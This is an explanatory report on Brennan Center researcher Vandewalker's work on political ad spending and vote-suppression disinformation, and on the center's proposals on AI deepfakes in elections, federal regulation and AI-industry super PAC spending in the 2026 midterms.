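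The researchers also examined the content of more than $250 million worth of ads about federal races that ran on Meta between Labor Day and Election Day. They used software to transcribe speech, read text in images and recognize faces. They then sorted the ads by tone and used a model trained on hand-labeled examples to sort them by goal.

Candidates put 57 percent of their money into promoting themselves. Outside groups put 65 percent of theirs, and national parties 59 percent, into ads that attacked an opponent or contrasted the two candidates. Candidates divided their money almost evenly between persuading voters (43 percent) and raising funds (42 percent), while outside groups spent 90 percent on persuasion. Fundraising accounted for 38 percent of spending for Democrats and 15 percent of spending for Republicans. Republicans and their allies spent 23 percent on getting people to vote,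 compared with 9 percent for Democrats.

The researchers measured tone differently for candidates and outside groups, so the contrast between them calls for some caution. They classified a candidate's ad only by who appeared in it, so an appeal for donations that named neither candidate counted as promotional, and candidates ran many fundraising ads. For other sponsors, software judged whether each reference to a candidate was favorable. Democrats also outspent Republicans almost three to one in this sample, and most of the money came from groups affiliated with the two presidential campaigns, so the differences between the parties may reflect Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's strategies more than lasting party habits.

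### False information about how to vote

Vandewalker was the sole author of *Digital Disinformation and Vote Suppression*, which the Brennan Center published two months before the 2020 presidential election. The paper addresses anonymous messages that give the wrong election day, a problem that disclosure does little to solve.

Lies meant to keep people from voting are older than the internet. In 2004, flyers in Franklin County, Ohio, told Republicans to vote on Tuesday and Democrats on Wednesday. In 2010, robocalls to African American households in Maryland implied that the governor had already won, so his supporters could stay home. Courts convicted the opposing candidate's campaign manager and a consultant of offenses connected with the calls. Social media made these lies cheaper to spread and easier to aim at particular groups. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency told Americans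 they could vote by text message, which no state allows. Vandewalker told Government Technology in 2020 that the agency was still active. During that year's primaries, Twitter users spread a false warning to people over 60 that the coronavirus was at every polling place.

These examples show that people keep trying to deceive voters, but not how many voters they fool. Vandewalker gave no estimate, and one would be hard to produce because someone who does not vote because of a false message may never learn that it was false.

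Most of his advice was for state and local election officials. He recommended that they decide in advance who will issue corrections, build contacts with community groups and local media, and use .gov web addresses, which are harder to imitate. Fewer than two in ten counties in the states likely to decide the 2020 election had a .gov address. He also warned officials not to repeat a falsehood while correcting it, because repetition might reinforce it, though psychologists have since found that this seldom happens. He argued that platforms should remove false voting information, preserve it for researchers and send corrections to the users who saw it. Facebook had once called such notices "challenging", but in 2020 it contacted users who had interacted with false claims about Covid-19.

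He wanted Congress to pass the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act. It would ban attempts to stop people from voting or registering, including by false or misleading statements, and set criminal penalties. Voters could sue, and the attorney general would have to issue corrections if local officials failed to. The House passed a version in 2019 as part of H.R. 1, which also contained the Honest Ads provisions, but the Senate did not pass it.

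A month after the report came out, Spencer Overton (2020), a law professor, gave a House subcommittee written testimony on disinformation aimed at Black voters. He thanked Vandewalker, among others, for exchanges that helped develop his ideas.

### Can the law punish lies about voting?

Free-speech advocates object to laws against election falsehoods because the government has to decide what is false, often in the middle of a campaign. Candidates can use complaints to harass opponents, and people may avoid making true claims that are hard to prove. Courts have taken these objections seriously. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. Federal appeals courts later struck down Minnesota and Ohio laws against false campaign statements.

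A law limited to voting procedures avoids most of that difficulty. Officials set the date of an election and the ways to vote, so a court can check a claim about them without judging anyone's politics. A lie about them can also keep someone from voting, and the polls may close before anyone corrects it. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The case was about clothing at polling places, so the Court did not rule on such a law, but the remark strongly suggests that one could survive a challenge.

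A ban on knowingly false statements made with intent to stop someone from voting does not cover honest mistakes or most jokes. A ban on misleading statements is harder to defend, because an accurate statement about long lines could mislead someone. The 2019 House bill also covered false claims about endorsements, which have nothing to do with how to vote.

The prosecution of Douglass Mackey shows why Vandewalker thought existing federal law was too weak. In 2016, Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. A jury convicted him in 2023 under a law against conspiring to violate people's rights. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts. A law against the deception itself would not require proof of a conspiracy.

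Vandewalker's advice that officials report false posts to platforms raised a related objection, that a government request to delete speech can amount to censorship. Two states and several social media users made that argument against federal officials in *Murthy v. Missouri*. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they had not shown standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials' requests amounted to censorship.

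The Trump administration sided with the critics and in early 2025 withdrew much of the federal help that Vandewalker's plan relied on. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence. In 2020, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had planned to pass officials' reports of disinformation to platforms. It now put disinformation staff on leave and stopped funding the center through which election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks. Vandewalker had urged election offices to join that center.

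## What has he contributed on generative AI since 2022?

Vandewalker has contributed very little on generative AI under his own name. No signed article, testimony, talk or press quotation of his has been found on chatbots, AI-made political ads or deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. His Brennan Center biography did not mention AI in mid-2025.

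His recent publications also focus on campaign finance. The Brennan Center's February 2026 *Money in Politics Roundup* lists two new pieces by him, one on MAGA Inc.'s fundraising and one on record spending in the 2025 state and local elections. His study of online ads in 2024 used machine learning to sort the ads, but it examined who paid for them and why.

He may have contributed to unsigned work on AI. The institute sent comments on AI in political ads to two federal agencies. He also co-wrote the February edition of the round-up, and the May edition includes an unsigned item on AI-generated images in a Kentucky primary. This is too little evidence to credit him with a position on AI. The institute does have a position, and two of his longtime co-authors, Lawrence Norden and Daniel Weiner, are among its main authors.

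### The Brennan Center's work on AI

In November 2023, Norden told senators in *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the institute had been studying AI and elections for more than a year, with help from technical experts and election officials. The institute published a series called AI and Democracy with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2023 and 2024. In a paper on regulating political deepfakes, Weiner and Norden predicted that people would remember the early 2020s as the start of the deepfake era in elections.

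In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to "save your vote" for the general election. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. The Brennan Center described them as the first known large-scale use of voice cloning to deter Americans from voting, and reported that the audio cost about $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. The lie resembles those in Vandewalker's 2020 paper on vote suppression, but telling it in a clone of the president's voice was new.

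The institute's fullest statement came after the election, in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), by Mekela Panditharatne, Norden, Joanna Zdanys, Weiner and Yasmin Abusaif. They found that foreign adversaries had filled copycat news sites with what looked like AI-written stories, and that campaigns had convincingly imitated politicians in misleading ads. Election officials had also tried using AI to draft social media posts and tell voters where to vote.

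Their recommendations go well beyond advertising. When government agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, they could disregard any sent by bots or under someone else's name. AI developers would have to disclose the sources of their training data and take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to voters. Election offices would need audits and human review for AI systems that flag voters as ineligible or check signatures on mail ballots. A faulty signature check, unlike a deepfake, can get an eligible voter's ballot rejected without anyone trying to deceive.

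By August 2026, Norden and his co-authors had turned their attention to chatbots in a brief called "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?" Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Norden, that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information and to create it.

### Did AI affect the elections?

The worst predictions for 2024 did not come true. Panditharatne and colleagues thought it would be an exaggeration to say that AI had transformed that year's US elections. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* covers incidents in the United States, India and Brazil, and acknowledges that no one has identified a direct, measurable effect on an election result.

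In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. The two institutes therefore largely agree about what happened that year but disagree about how reassuring it is.

The Brennan Center replies, in part, that the damage is gradual. If convincing fakes are common, people find it harder to know what to believe, and a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and Americans have had many other reasons to distrust elections since 2020. The institute says that misuse of AI is already eroding trust in elections but concedes that such effects are hard to measure.

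The other part of the reply is that the technology was new. Panditharatne and colleagues expected the experiments of 2024 to become a regular part of campaigns within a few years, and that prediction has held up well. By June 2026, AI-generated attack ads were "everywhere", according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Their targets had included Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Zohran Mamdani during his campaign for mayor of New York.

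Wide use doesn't prove that the ads work, though. In the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, the two biggest-spending outside groups both used AI imagery, according to an unsigned item in the May issue of the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026). One group showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, holding hands and dining with two left-wing Democrats. The other, which supported Massie, showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, running from a battlefield while Donald Trump fired a rifle. Gallrein won, but because both sides used fakes, his victory doesn't show whether the fakes persuaded anyone.

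### Labels and time-limited bans

Lawmakers have mostly chosen either to make advertisers label deepfakes or to ban some deepfakes shortly before an election. The Brennan Center wants both, for different kinds of content.

Panditharatne and colleagues proposed requiring candidates, parties and other political groups to attach a clear disclaimer to manipulated images, video or audio. The rule would apply only if the manipulation gave a reasonable viewer or listener a significantly different understanding of what someone had said or done, so ordinary editing would need no label. The Massie dinner would probably need one, because it could pass for a real event. The battlefield ad is harder to classify, since its sponsor could say that nobody would mistake it for news footage.

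Major platforms would also have to note the manipulation in their public files of political ads. Vandewalker and Norden had supported such files in 2018 as a way to show who was buying ads. Campaign chatbots and social media bots would carry labels identifying them as artificial.

Requiring disclaimers would not have stopped the New Hampshire robocalls, because someone secretly impersonating a president would not add one. For such cases, Panditharatne and colleagues proposed a ban, in the 60 days before an election, on knowingly and intentionally spreading deepfakes with a strong potential to suppress votes. Their examples include fake footage of inaccessible polling places and of election officials turning voters away. In 2020, Vandewalker had endorsed laws against lying about how to vote. Panditharatne and colleagues wanted laws of that kind to cover AI expressly and to apply to developers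 who deliberately design tools to disenfranchise people.

The 60-day window restricts speech only when a correction has the least time to reach voters. It also leaves a gap, because a fake released in the summer can still be circulating in November, shared by people who believe it and so are not breaking the law. A ban on fake polling-place footage is easier to defend on free-speech grounds than a ban on deepfakes of candidates, which would bring courts closer to judging satire and political argument.

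The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that labels have small or uncertain effects. That is a serious problem if labels are meant to stop people from believing fakes. A labeling law might even backfire if viewers come to assume that anything unlabeled is real. The Brennan Center's case is stronger if the purpose is disclosure, because voters can have an interest in knowing that a scene never happened even if the information rarely changes a vote. Vandewalker and Norden had reasoned similarly about Russian ads. But this defense supports only a modest law and gives little reason to expect labels to protect trust in elections.

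States have quickly passed laws on political deepfakes. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reported that 26 states had such laws in December 2025. The number was 29 by May 2026, when Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that Maryland's legislature had sent the governor another such bill. Most of the laws require disclosure rather than banning deepfakes outright. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told The American Prospect (2026) that legislation was "a noble effort" but would end up addressing "yesterday's problems". That criticism applies best to laws that name particular techniques, and a test based on what a reasonable viewer would believe should stay relevant for longer.

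There is still no federal rule on AI in political ads. In October 2023 the Brennan Center urged the FEC to write one, in support of a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen. Federal law already forbids "fraudulent misrepresentation", which includes a candidate falsely claiming to speak for a rival and someone posing as a campaign to raise money. The center wanted the FEC to update its rules to cover deliberately deceptive AI content used in those ways.

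The FEC closed the matter in September 2024 without starting a rulemaking. Commissioner Sean Cooksey defended the decision by citing unclear legal authority, the agency's lack of technical expertise and constitutional concerns. He also thought case-by-case enforcement made more sense while campaigns were using relatively little AI. That last reason is less convincing now, but the question of authority is harder to dismiss, and the Brennan Center had itself acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would probably need an act of Congress. By October 2025 the FEC could not have adopted a rule anyway, because it had only two members and no quorum.

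The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, has done somewhat more. It banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and considered rules for deepfakes in television and radio ads. In a comment to the FCC, the Brennan Center pointed out that Trump had shared AI images falsely suggesting that Taylor Swift endorsed him, and that a super PAC supporting one of his primary opponents had faked his voice in a television ad. Panditharatne and colleagues also wanted Congress to close a loophole that allows some political robocalls to landlines without prior consent.

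### The AI industry's super PACs

The AI industry began funding its own super PACs in the 2026 midterms, which connected AI to Vandewalker's older subject, campaign finance. His colleagues at the Brennan Center wrote its early accounts of these groups. In the center's October *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), Anna Massoglia described the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that expected to raise $100 million. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz pledged $50 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged another $50 million. Meta separately promised tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups working on state politics.

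Massoglia connected the money to a fight over whether states can regulate AI. Republicans in Congress had tried to block them from doing so in 2025, and all but one senator voted to take that provision out of the budget bill. Its supporters planned to try again. She also found that Tools for Humanity, a company cofounded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC Vandewalker has followed most closely, a week before Trump's second inauguration.

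The AI industry was divided. Anthropic funded a rival nonprofit, Public First Action, whose allied super PACs supported candidates who favored AI safety rules. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Both are very large sums for a House primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and promised not to take his cues from either company. The better-funded side lost, but the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's ads caused Bores's defeat.

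Published totals for the whole industry vary because they measure different things:

- AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by late June, according to OpenSecrets figures in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Public First's affiliates accounted for $16.6 million of that.
- The two largest AI groups had raised more than $200 million by their own count and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).
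- AI companies and leading individuals in the industry had given more than $180 million to allied super PACs and dark money groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published in late September.

A larger figure of $321 million, which circulated in May, covered 14 super PACs funded by AI and cryptocurrency companies (The Nation, 2026). Leading the Future still had $31 million ready to spend in mid-July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

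Much of the advertising avoided AI, the subject its funders cared about. Eric Petry, Vandewalker's co-author on the online ad study, reported in the May round-up that the groups fighting over Bores ran ads about immigration and health care but not AI. The same network also made opposite partisan appeals. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad, from the super PAC Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

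The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance rules, argues that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 that industry spent $40 million to help elect a Republican senator in Ohio and $10 million each on Democrats in Michigan and Arizona. An industry that wants particular laws has good reason to support friendly candidates in both parties and little reason to draw voters' attention to those laws. This strategy may be riskier for AI. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash.

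Industry super PACs differ from the shadow campaigns Vandewalker became known for studying. An industry super PAC may support dozens of candidates and have no special connection with any of them, so stricter coordination rules would barely affect it. His concern about what winners owe their donors still applies, perhaps more directly, because the donors want something specific from Congress.

Disclosure helps only partly, because a viewer who sees the name "Think Big" at the end of an ad about immigration learns nothing about AI. Petry's preferred remedies are the Honest Ads Act and the Disclose Act, which would make groups that spend on federal campaigns reveal their major donors. Neither would limit how much an AI company could give.

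Vandewalker appears to have made no public comment on these super PACs. The Nation quoted Weiner, also of the Brennan Center, who blamed the lack of real limits for giving an opening to "industries that have a very clear agenda".
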